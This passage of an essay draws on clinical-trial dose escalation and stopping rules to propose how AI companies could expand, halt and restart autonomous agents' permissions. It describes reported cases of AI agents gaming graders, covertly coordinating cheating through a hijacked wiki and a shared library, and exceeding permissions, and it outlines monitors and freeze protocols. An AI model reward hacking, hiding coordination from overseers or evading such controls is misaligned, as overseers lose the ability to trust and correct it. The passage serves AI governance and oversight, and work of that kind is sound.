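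The model's usual cyber safeguards were off in these tests, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, flagged concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 such completions in every ten million.

A 30% target is too high for harms like these. Cancer trials can accept that rate because the drug that harms patients might also help them, but nobody would accept agents that disable a monitor in three projects out of ten. A company would probably want a limit of 1%, 0.1% or less, depending on the harm.

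Lowering the target in BOIN would not be enough. With a target of 0.1%, the formulas give boundaries of about 0.08% and 0.12%. Three clean runs have an observed rate of zero, which is below both boundaries, so the rule would raise the dose even though three runs provide almost no evidence about a 0.1% risk. In a cancer trial, raising the dose early after three clean results is a tolerable gamble because results from the next few patients will soon lead to a correction if the dose is too high. With a very low target, even the next few hundred runs may not reveal the mistake.

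The company should instead move up only when the data rule out a rate above its limit, which is closer to how overdose control works. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n when n is large, since −log(0.05) is 2.996. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

Requiring a perfect record has a drawback, which is that good models will sometimes fail. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one event in 300 runs. The company can make the rule fairer without making it weaker by doing more runs and allowing a few events:

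| True event rate | 3+3 moves up | No events in 300 runs | At most 2 events in 630 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 69% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 3% | 99% | about 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 74% | 97% |

Both of the larger tests pass a model at the 1% limit only 5% of the time, but the longer one rejects far fewer safe models. Reviewers could apply the longer test just by counting, as they can with 3+3. The company would have to fix the number of runs in advance, because a team that could keep testing until the results looked good would pass unsafe models more often.

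Drug developers could never test on this scale. Bende and Németh cite average costs of $1.4 million to $6.6 million for a phase I study in the United States, and each extra volunteer puts another person at risk. AI agents can repeat a task in parallel, and the company can wipe the environment afterwards. Anthropic's agents cost $22 an hour in the project on weak supervisors, and at that rate 3,000 eight-hour runs would cost about $530,000. Companies already run tests of this size. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit with 2,300 sessions in about 1,150 scenarios.

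All of these calculations assume independent runs. Copies of one model share their faults, so 3,000 runs of similar tasks provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would.

### Harms that can happen only once

Thousands of test runs are most useful for harms that a company can survive and learn from. Suppose a fault makes agents delete a colleague's files once in every 10,000 tasks. There is a 74% chance that it won't appear in 3,000 test runs. If the company then runs 10,000 tasks a day, the fault will appear about once a day, and staff can restore the files and correct the fault.

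That approach fails when a single event is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the fault made agents copy the company's most capable model to an outside server, the first occurrence might be impossible to undo. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and at 10,000 tasks a day, a rate at that limit would still produce an event every 100 days on average. The runs would also have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. A test with a simulated server, for example, might miss a fault that occurs only when agents can reach a real one.

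Some decisions cannot be repeated. When a company lets agents design the training of its next model, it makes that choice once for each model, and the next time both the agents and the model are different. A thousand rehearsals on small models would show how often the agents sabotage small models, but the 3/n rule cannot be used to predict whether they would behave the same way with the real successor.

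For these harms, the company needs to limit what a single failure can do, with barriers that hold even if the agents misbehave. It can also count the attempts they block, which should outnumber the successful ones. A rise in blocked attempts is a good reason to refuse an increase. A low count is weaker evidence of safety, because nobody knows how many blocked attempts to expect for each one that gets through.

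## What should halt the increases, and who may restart them?

Refusing an increase leaves agents with every permission they already have. If those permissions are the problem, the company has to withdraw some of them, and it should decide beforehand what would trigger a withdrawal. Drug trials have stopping rules for this purpose, but two trials in which volunteers died show that following such rules is harder than writing them. In one, staff gave five men another dose the morning after a sixth had gone to hospital. In the other, researchers carried on after results that should have made them pause.

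### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule must specify which events count, how many trigger it, what stops, who decides, and what evidence would permit a restart.

Clinicians usually grade harms from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). They also distinguish severe events from serious ones. A severe headache is intense but may do no lasting damage, while a serious event kills, threatens life, disables someone or puts them in hospital. Under EMA's guideline on first-in-human trials, a trial in healthy volunteers should stop after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two members of the same cohort, even if they affect different organs. Without the clause about different organs, a team could dismiss one person's migraine and another's rash as unrelated.

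The rule requires a second severe reaction because some people would fall ill even without the drug. Suppose six people take a drug, and 2% of volunteers would have a severe reaction with or without it. If the drug is harmless, stopping at one reaction would halt 11% of cohorts, while stopping at two would halt only 0.6%. If the drug causes severe reactions in 30% of people, stopping at one would halt 88% of cohorts and stopping at two would halt 58%. Serious events are bad enough to justify the extra false alarms from stopping at one.

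Stops also differ in scope. A volunteer whose liver enzymes pass a set limit may stop taking the drug while the rest of the cohort continues, but a death will normally stop the whole trial. Staff can stop dosing in minutes on their own authority. Under European Union law, however, restarting after a safety halt counts as a substantial modification of the trial and needs new authorisation.

An AI company would need larger stops than a clinic does. Because copies of a model share their faults, the company should withdraw a misused permission from every project that has it, and not just shut down the agent that misused it. One possible grading is:

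| Event | What stops | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to exceed its permission and a barrier blocks it | That agent's task | A reviewer from another team |
| An agent exceeds its permission without harming outsiders, or blocked attempts reach a set weekly number | The permission, in every project | A safety committee outside the research teams |
| An agent disables a monitor, tampers with its successor's training or harms outsiders | All of that model's work above the lowest permission level | People outside the company |

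### Rennes, January 2016

The Portuguese company Bial hoped its drug BIA 10-2474 would relieve pain by blocking FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. In 2015, a contractor, Biotrial, began testing the drug on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France.

The trial followed the usual order. Volunteers first took single doses, which rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. Other groups then took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg. Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues (2016) report in *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* that 84 volunteers had gone through these stages without a severe adverse event.

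The next group began on 6 January 2016 at 50 mg a day, with six men on the drug and two people on placebo. Each earlier step had doubled the repeated dose, but this one multiplied it by two and a half. On the fifth day, one of the six fell ill and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. Biotrial stopped the trial later that day.

The first man became brain dead and died on 17 January. The other five also went to hospital, and four of them had neurological symptoms. Brain scans showed damage on both sides, mainly in the hippocampi, which are important for memory, and in part of the brainstem. Kerbrat and colleagues describe one survivor who was left with memory problems and another who still had poor coordination.

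France's social affairs inspectorate blamed Biotrial for giving the other volunteers another dose without first checking on the man in hospital. It also blamed the company for not telling them about him, which left them unable to reconsider taking part, and for not alerting the medicines agency until 14 January, three days after it stopped the trial. Nobody knows whether the sixth dose made any of the five men worse, but postponing it for a day would have had almost no downside.

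An expert committee convened by the French medicines agency concluded that the cause was probably the drug acting on something in the brain other than FAAH. It pointed to the drug's poor specificity, its likely build-up in the brain, and repeated doses far above what was needed to block FAAH completely. The highest doses therefore added risk but little of the intended effect.

Later laboratory work supports the committee's explanation. Van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues found that the drug also blocked several other enzymes that process fats and disturbed the fats in human nerve cells grown in the laboratory (*Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, 2017). A more selective FAAH inhibitor did not block those enzymes. These results make an off-target effect more likely, but they don't show which enzyme, if any, caused the injuries.

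TGN1412 had harmed people because its intended effect was too strong, whereas BIA 10-2474 seems to have harmed them through an unintended effect. A rule to stop only for excessive FAAH inhibition would have missed that harm. Stopping rules therefore need a general category for serious events that nobody can yet explain.

In a repeated-dose trial, the next dose goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. The staff on duty that morning should have had to justify continuing. The problem is worse in automated research, because agents act every few seconds and will keep going while people discuss what happened. A company should therefore freeze the permission before investigating. This is much easier than interrupting a patient's treatment, since agents can usually resume from a saved state.

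### Jesse Gelsinger, September 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a genetic disease in which the liver cannot clear ammonia properly. He controlled it with medicine and a low-protein diet. He joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a gene therapy meant eventually for babies with the fatal form.

The researchers used a disabled cold virus to carry a working copy of the gene into the liver. They raised the dose in six steps, and Gelsinger was the eighteenth volunteer and was in the highest-dose group. He received the virus on 13 September 1999 and had a massive immune reaction. His organs failed, and he died four days later.

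The FDA then examined the trial's records and found that earlier volunteers had shown liver toxicity that, under the protocol, should have made the researchers halt and consult the agency. The researchers had continued and had not reported these results promptly. Gelsinger's ammonia level before the infusion was also above the protocol's limit, so he should not have received the virus that day. The consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after high doses of an earlier version of the treatment.

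James Wilson, who directed the institute that ran the trial, had founded a company, Genovo, that paid for part of the institute's research and had rights to commercialise its discoveries. Both Wilson and the university held shares in Genovo. In 2005 the university and a hospital in Washington each paid the US government slightly more than $500,000 to settle claims over the trial. The government alleged that the researchers' reports had misrepresented their clinical findings. The settlement included no admission of wrongdoing.

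Nobody has shown that money led the researchers to continue. A less sinister explanation is that the earlier volunteers' liver abnormalities were temporary, and each recovery would have made the next abnormal test look more like an ordinary side effect. But the trial's protocol set a limit so that nobody would have to make that judgement while hoping to reach the last dose. The committee in the rViscumin trial made a similar judgement when it reclassified a dose-limiting event because it had cleared up within a day, though nobody died as a result in that trial.

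An AI company will have a stronger incentive to avoid a halt than Genovo did. Its staff hold shares, its competitors keep working during any halt, and agents that overstep usually do no visible damage the first few times. Even if the people who run the research are honest, they should not decide whether an event is grounds for a halt.

### Who should be able to say no?

In large drug trials, a data monitoring board makes much of this judgement. Its members are typically doctors and a statistician with no financial stake in the result. A separate statistician shows them how patients on each treatment are doing, in a closed session without the investigators. The board can then recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or end. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but if it ignored a recommendation to stop and another patient died, it would find that decision hard to justify.

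Phase I trials rarely have such a board. A small committee, usually the lead investigator and the sponsor's medical staff, decides whether to raise the dose. FDA guidance suggests considering an independent board for early trials with unusually high risks. Automated AI research would surely qualify, since its harms could reach people who never volunteered.

AI companies' published policies are vague about who could halt work and who could restart it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used safety frameworks, laws and other public documents to map who controls what at a generic AI company. They found nobody named as having authority to pause or restrict work, or as responsible for reporting incidents. One party may temporarily widen a model's deployment before an audit, but the documents give no one a matching power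 to narrow it. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, and Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot check what happens in practice.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes the most detailed answer so far, a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that draws on risk management in other dangerous industries. Before a research project starts, people would sort the actions they expect the AI to take into risk tiers. Routine actions would go ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model will be trained or tested, would need a written case and human approval.

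Under the proposal, automated monitors can freeze a run immediately, but only a person on an external review panel can lift the freeze. The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. Creating or promoting a successor model always requires human approval, however well the earlier work has gone.

This puts the authority to restart where the Gelsinger case suggests it should be. It also accounts for how fast agents act. When cheating spread through Google DeepMind's swarm of 100 agents, the contest collapsed in about half an hour, and people read the agents' complaints only afterwards, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026). A board that meets monthly, or even daily, cannot stop a collapse that fast, but it can decide what happens after an automatic freeze.

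Ginns and colleagues tested the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had already done in experiments. The design would have stopped three before they took effect, but the other two would have passed the point at which a freeze prevents the harm. Five cases chosen by the designers cannot give a failure rate, but they show that the design would need a way to limit damage after a late stop. A late stop may not help at all with harms that can happen only once, such as the theft of a company's best model.

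An external panel could also be too cautious. If people blame it for every accident but not for lost research, its members will have little reason to lift a freeze. They may also depend on the company to explain what happened. A written case is useful only if reviewers can check the evidence behind it, which will get harder as agents write more of the cases. A deadline for the panel's decision would help with excessive caution, provided the freeze stays in place if the panel misses it.

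### What evidence would justify a restart?

An AI company can often repeat an event by restoring the agents, tools and task from shortly before it in a sealed copy of its systems and running them many times. By contrast, after the Rennes trial, no doctor could ethically have given another healthy man 50 mg a day to see whether the injury happened again.

If the event recurs, engineers can try a fix and repeat the test enough times that a useless fix would have less than a 5% chance of passing every run. That takes 14 runs without the event if it had recurred in 20% of runs, and about 300 if it had recurred in 1%. The tests should vary the task and the setting, as with sentinel runs.

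Two results should not count as grounds for a restart. The first is a failure to reproduce the event in the sealed copy. The event may have been a fluke, but the copy may also lack whatever set it off, just as ordinary blood tests lacked the conditions that made TGN1412 dangerous. The second is a pass on the exact test the model failed, if engineers trained the model until it passed, because it may have learned to recognise that test.

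Even after a convincing repair, the company should restart at a lower dose. It could return the permission to one project, with a sentinel run as before, and extend it again in steps. The reviewers who approve the restart should write down what they think caused the event. If the same kind of event happens again, their explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the next restart should require stronger evidence.

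### Reporting deadlines and the German wiki

A board or regulator can only act on events it hears about. In US drug trials, the sponsor must report an unexpected serious reaction that the drug may have caused within 15 calendar days, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. EU deadlines are similar. Doctors running the trial must tell the sponsor much sooner, normally within 24 hours in the EU, so that no one person holds up the report.

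An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is a good test of whether similar duties would work for AI. OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German-language wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in the company's evaluation tasks. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts more than 15,000 edits in May and June. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web; no monitoring system brought them to public attention. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

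Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known about the wiki incident. Reuters reported that officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach (*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Moody (2026) says in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known many months before. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that it knew before the Hugging Face attack in July, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on the wiki just before the activity stopped. Those visits suggest that someone at OpenAI had noticed, but they don't show how senior the people who knew were.

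OpenAI said it had no suitable procedure. It had treated misalignment mostly as a matter for research publications, and it considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face breach with the usual playbook for security incidents. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI підтверджує «інцидент у вікі» з захопленням німецького форуму*, reports this explanation and OpenAI's insistence that its legal team did not obstruct the investigation. OpenAI also said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Its statement did not give the date it learned of the incident.

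The complaint about standards has some merit. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code OpenAI signed covers security breaches and serious harm, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

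Drug regulators' definition of a serious event includes medically important events that did not kill or hospitalise anyone but might have done so without treatment. The AI equivalent would be any case in which agents act outside their permission, even if the damage is trivial. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to report the wiki incident regardless of how much harm it thought the incident had caused.

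At Hugging Face, the agents again used a shared online service to coordinate their cheating. How much an earlier report would have helped depends on when OpenAI learned about the wiki, which is disputed. If it knew by June, the case resembles Gelsinger's, because a milder warning came before the serious event and should have prompted a pause. If it found out only in August, no reporting deadline could have prevented the attack, and the failure was that nobody noticed thousands of posts for two months.

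A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an event gives it a reason not to look for events. Reports should state when the event began as well as when staff first noticed it. A company that regularly takes two months to notice its agents' behaviour has a monitoring problem, even if it files every report on time.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This is an improvement, but Mowshowitz argues that companies should not choose which events to disclose, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that a lasting solution would need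 broader laws. The Gelsinger case suggests that they are right, but also that a legal duty to report is not enough, because his researchers had one and the FDA still learned the full story only after he died.

### When a rule stops too much

Even after cases like these, making stopping rules as sensitive as possible can lead people to ignore them. Hospitals have tried something similar with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of these systems and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Overriding them was often reasonable, because many were unimportant, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless warnings a day can easily dismiss an important one too.

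AI companies' agents do so much that a rule halting research at every flag would stop it almost immediately, even at a flag rate as low as the one Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1. A better rule would count minor events and halt research when there are clearly more than usual.

Suppose agents normally make five blocked attempts a week to exceed their permission, and the attempts occur independently. Chance alone will then produce some bad weeks. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, gives the cost of different limits:

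| Halt when the weekly count reaches | False halts per year | Chance of a halt in the first week if the true rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 93% |
| 12 | 0.3 | 82% |

A limit of six catches nearly every real change, but it also halts research in 20 ordinary weeks a year. Staff would soon expect each halt to be a false alarm, and managers would look for ways around the rule. A limit of 10 or 12 misses a few more changes in the first week but gives people more reason to take each halt seriously. The limit for the worst events should stay at one, because they should be rare enough that a single case is informative.

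Too many halts would also overwork the people who lift them. If the five members of an external panel divided 100 freezes a day among themselves and spent half an hour on each, every member would need ten hours a day. They would probably start approving restarts without reading the evidence. The panel should review only top-grade events, and people inside the company but outside the project can handle the rest.

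Harsh rules can also discourage reporting. An engineer who knows that reporting one odd log entry will stop 40 projects for a week may decide that the entry is probably harmless. Companies can reduce this pressure by keeping stops for minor events short and by never penalising the person who triggered the stop, even if it was a false alarm.

Some overrides are good, as when the ssHHT investigators refused to jump to the highest dose. Anyone should be free to override a protocol to be more cautious. Overrides that are less cautious than the protocol should require a named person and a written reason, and the outside board should see all of them. If staff override a rule most of the time, the board should change it or find out why they ignore it. The board should not loosen the rule during a halt, when everyone knows which projects the change would release.

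## How long should one wait before the next increase?

Stopping rules only catch harms that appear during the observation window, and some harms take weeks or months to appear. A dangerous dose passes review if the window is too short, but too long a window keeps sick patients waiting for a drug that might help them. In AI research, a long wait has the further drawback that the models may improve before the review ends.

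### How trial teams choose the window

Trial teams start with how long the drug stays in the body. About 3% of a single dose is left after five half-lives. Repeated doses build up on the same schedule, so after five half-lives the drug has reached about 97% of its steady level. If a patient takes a dose every τ hours and the half-life is h hours, the steady level is

1 / (1 − 2^(−τ/h))

times the level after the first dose. With a dose every eight hours, a drug with a half-life of four hours builds up to 1.3 times the first level, and one with a half-life of 29 hours builds up to 5.7 times.

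Harm may take longer to appear than the drug takes to build up, so teams also look at when harms appeared in animals and in people who took similar drugs. Cancer trials usually count dose-limiting events only during the first treatment cycle, which often lasts three or four weeks. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) cites data from trials of the cancer drug bortezomib, in which 54% of the dose-limiting events came after the first cycle.

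### Fialuridine, 1993

In the early 1990s, the only approved drug for chronic hepatitis B was interferon. Patients had to inject it, and it suppressed the virus in about a third of them. Fialuridine looked much better. Patients took it by mouth, and it resembled a building block of DNA closely enough that the virus incorporated it into its own DNA, which interrupted copying.

By 1993, 67 patients had taken fialuridine for two to four weeks. In the most recent trial, at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 24 patients took it for 28 days in four dose groups, and the investigators assessed each dose before starting the next. Side effects were mild, and nobody needed a lower dose. But the virus came back in most patients after treatment, so the investigators planned a new trial that extended treatment to 24 weeks and kept the daily doses, 0.10 and 0.25 mg per kilogram, within the range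 they had already tested.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reported in its *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) that ten patients started treatment between 23 March and 21 April, without the usual delay to watch for harm. All ten had taken the drug in the previous trial, and the staff knew them well. Five more patients started in June.

For eight weeks the side effects were fairly mild. In early June, nausea, vomiting and cramps became more common. On 22 June, the investigators met the sponsor, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week, because virus levels had fallen in all ten patients and were undetectable in six. Three days later, a man went to hospital with a failing liver, 17 days after he had stopped taking the drug. The investigators halted the trial the next day.

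Halting the trial came too late for most of the first ten patients. *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995) reports that seven patients developed severe liver damage that kept getting worse after they stopped the drug. Five died, and the other two survived after liver transplants. One of those who died, a 52-year-old man, had no new complaints on the day the trial ended and his liver still worked well, but he died 20 days later. Staff had been examining the patients and testing their blood every one to two weeks, so more frequent checks of the same kind would probably not have helped.

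The drug had also damaged the patients' mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and carry their own DNA. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* explains that fialuridine inhibited the enzyme that copies this DNA, so cells gradually lost it. Attarwala notes that animal tests had shown no sign of this danger, even at a hundred times the human dose. *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)* attributes this to a transporter that carries the drug into human mitochondria but is absent from rodent mitochondria. That does not explain why dogs and monkeys also seemed unharmed.

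The investigators had also underestimated how long the drug stayed in the body. Early measurements put its half-life at one to four hours, but a more sensitive test, ready only in mid-June 1993, put it at 28 to 30 hours. Patients took three doses a day, so by the formula above the drug could have built up to nearly six times its first level, if most of it left the body that slowly. Even so, it would have reached its steady level in about six days. A window based on the correct half-life would still have closed weeks before anyone fell seriously ill, because damage kept building up after the drug level stopped rising.

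### The warnings that looked like hepatitis

Patient 4D in the 28-day trial died four months after his last dose. The investigators discussed his death with Lilly, the ethics board, outside pathologists and the FDA. He had had gallbladder surgery since his last dose, which made the cause harder to determine, and they did not attribute the death to fialuridine. The Institute of Medicine later called it the first unequivocal fialuridine death. The trial had followed patients for six months, so the death fell within the follow-up period, but at the time nobody could tell what had caused it.

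Blood tests were just as hard to read. Liver enzymes usually rise when the liver is damaged, but in hepatitis B they also rise when a treatment works and the body clears infected cells. After intense discussion, the investigators, Lilly and the FDA left enzyme rises out of the rules for reducing the dose, to avoid stopping a successful treatment. Enzymes rose only slightly in most of the patients who died, so a rule based on them would have given little warning.

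An FDA task force reviewed the earlier trials, assuming that the drugs had caused every suspicious event. On that assumption, 24 of 79 patients had shown signs of liver damage from fialuridine or a closely related drug. The Institute of Medicine objected that most approved drugs for serious diseases would fail such a test, because it attributes all the effects of the disease to the drug. The Institute found no negligence and doubted that even its own recommendations would have prevented the deaths. An NIH panel had already called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The FDA had formally warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol requirements.

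The Institute of Medicine is probably right that nobody could have predicted the harm from the available data, but the investigators could still have limited it by staggering when patients started. Suppose one patient had started every four weeks. When the first fell ill in week 13, only two would have been taking the drug for more than two months, instead of ten. However, starting ten patients would have taken 36 weeks, which is a long time for people with a dangerous infection. The Institute of Medicine recommended that teams planning long trials consider whether they have enough evidence of safety to enrol a large group at once, and that trials of drugs that may alter DNA include at least six months of follow-up.

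### Deciding before everyone has finished

Long observation windows can leave a trial waiting most of the time, because the ordinary continual reassessment method cannot recommend the next dose until every current patient has finished the window. If one patient joins each week and the window is 28 days, three of the first four patients are still under observation when the fifth arrives.

In 2000, Cheung and Chappell proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), a version that uses incomplete results. A patient halfway through the window without a dose-limiting event counts as half a patient, while a patient who has an event counts fully, whenever it happens. In the formula in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, the estimated event rate F at a dose becomes wF, where w is the patient's weight, between 0 and 1.

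Suppose the window is 12 weeks and six patients have taken the same dose without an event. Two have finished, two have reached week six and two have reached week three, so their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. If the dose really harms 30% of patients, the method puts the probability of seeing no events so far at

(1 − 0.3)² × (1 − 0.15)² × (1 − 0.075)² ≈ 0.30

Counting all six as finished would give 0.7⁶, or 0.12, and make the dose look safer than it is. Counting only the two who have finished would give 0.7², or 0.49, and ignore what the other four have shown so far.

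TITE-CRM can save a lot of time. Yin and colleagues reanalysed a pancreatic cancer trial that used it and took 75 weeks. Waiting for each patient to finish would have taken 162 weeks with the same patients. They also found an unexplained exception to the trial's rules, which required two patients to complete nine weeks before anyone got a higher dose. The fifth patient got one when only the first had finished. Outsiders can rarely spot such exceptions, because only 5 of the 61 TITE-CRM trials in the review published enough detail for anyone to repeat even the final analysis.

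The method also depends on knowing roughly when harm appears. Designers can choose weights other than the simple proportion. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a radiotherapy trial with a 52-week window in which a patient without an event counts for 60% after eight weeks and 80% after twelve. Proportional weights would give 15% at eight weeks, so the designers presumably expected most harms to come early.

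With fialuridine, even proportional weights would have misled the investigators. After eight of the 24 planned weeks, each of the first ten patients would have counted as a third of a patient. If a drug severely harms 70% of people, as fialuridine did in that group, this weighting implies about a 7% chance that all ten would have clean records at that point. The investigators would therefore have taken ten clean records as good evidence that the drug was safer than that. But clean records were almost certain at eight weeks, because the harm had not had time to appear. An AI company would seldom know how long a new kind of harm takes to appear, so it should give partial windows little or no weight until it knows.

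### Which harms in AI research would appear late?

Software faults often stay hidden until unusual conditions trigger them. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before release, all of which had passed the checks in place at the time. A website bug tends to cause a visible failure, but a bug in research code may only make an experiment's results slightly wrong, and researchers may rely on those results for months.

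Flawed evaluations are worse because they affect every decision based on their scores. A test that misses some kinds of cheating will favour training methods that produce those kinds, and agents will then build on those methods. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) describes how errors accumulate this way when an automated process accepts a defective step as complete.

Traits that a successor model inherits may take even longer to appear. If agents write some of its training data or the code that rewards it, nobody can see the full effect until the company has trained the successor and put it into use. By then so much else will have changed that the cause may be hard to identify, as it was with patient 4D.

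Staff can also gradually lose their understanding of the research. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks don't show how common the problem is, but it would be easy to miss while the agents work well. A team could check for it by using the same kind of planted faults that are used to test reviewers, and having staff find and fix one every month without help from agents.

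For the other three harms, the company should keep following a project's output after its window closes, as the fialuridine investigators followed their patients. That requires labelling all code, data and results with the model that produced them and the permission it had. If a fault turns up five months later, staff can find everything else made under the same conditions. The control projects should also keep the old permission for several months, to help staff tell whether a rise in bugs comes from the agents, new hires or a rushed deadline. Without that comparison, managers would tend to choose the explanation that lets the increases continue.

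### How much the models improve during the wait

Anthropic says that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If the doubling time is T, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) during a wait of length t:

| Length of the wait | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
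|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 13 weeks | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| 26 weeks | 1.8x | 2.8x | 8x |

The last column shows what would happen if the current pace doubled again. Task length is only a rough stand-in for dose, since a model that can work twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

Whether this growth affects the dose depends on what the company freezes during the wait. If it froze only the agents' permissions and replaced the model whenever a better one was ready, the reviewers would be judging evidence after 13 weeks that came mostly from weaker models than the one then at work. If the company instead froze the model but let managers widen its permissions, the dose would rise more obviously.

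Holding the dose constant requires freezing both, along with the tools and the software that coordinates the agents. The agents' shared code and notes should keep accumulating, because a long window is meant partly to reveal harm from that accumulation.

A company that refused to freeze the model would have to keep its windows short. To limit growth in task length to 25% during a window, it could wait at most 5.6 weeks if task length doubles every four months, or 2.8 weeks if it doubles every two months. In either case, the company would not have enough time to detect a harm that emerges as slowly as fialuridine's did.

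If the company freezes both, it will probably go on training new models during the wait. After 13 weeks the next one may be 1.7 times as capable by this measure, so the step up to it will be larger than it would have been without the wait. The company could compensate by giving the new model narrower permissions at first, or by testing an intermediate version. It would also have to do three months of research without its best model, which would put it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

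### When harm outruns the reviewers

Other harms are over before anyone reviews them. The clearest example so far is Google DeepMind's swarm of 100 mathematical agents, in which cheating spread through a shared library. The researchers set up the swarm as a simulated scientific conference and told the agents that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the run began at 11:18, one agent found a flaw in the grader at 12:15, and no problems were left 27 minutes later.

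According to The Next Web, the grader blocked four commands in the proof language but not local notation. An agent could therefore redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unsolved conjecture trivially true without altering its text.

This flaw had been there from the start, but a review at noon would have found only 42 minutes of honest work. A review at one o'clock would have come too late to protect anything. The harm took too long to appear for a short observation window to catch it, and then happened too quickly for hourly reviews to prevent it.

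Someone watching only the number of solved problems might not have noticed anything wrong, because the swarm's pace only about doubled, from one problem every 92 seconds before the discovery to one every 48 seconds afterwards. The warning sign was that the solved problems included open conjectures, which should have taken far longer. In the fialuridine trial, too, the investigators continued on 22 June because they had the results they were hoping for.

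The agents couldn't alert anyone in time, because nobody was reading their complaints. According to *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, 62 agents never learned of the flaw and kept working on hard proofs until the problems ran out. Slow enforcement also encouraged the cheating. One agent saw others' fake proofs go through without penalty, decided the warning was a bluff, and joined in. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

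An automatic freeze works only if a monitor recognises the problem. A company can also slow the channels through which harm spreads. Pesce compares this to a nuclear reactor, which operators can control only because a small fraction of its neutrons (under 1%) arrive seconds late and slow the chain reaction to a manageable pace. If the conference's library had released new proofs only after a separate checker or a person examined them, other agents could still have found the flaw themselves, but they would not have learned it from the library within minutes.

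Such a delay would slow honest collaboration too. It should apply to results that other agents can reuse and not to warnings, because agents also used the shared channels to expose the fraud.

### Counting the wait in work or in model generations

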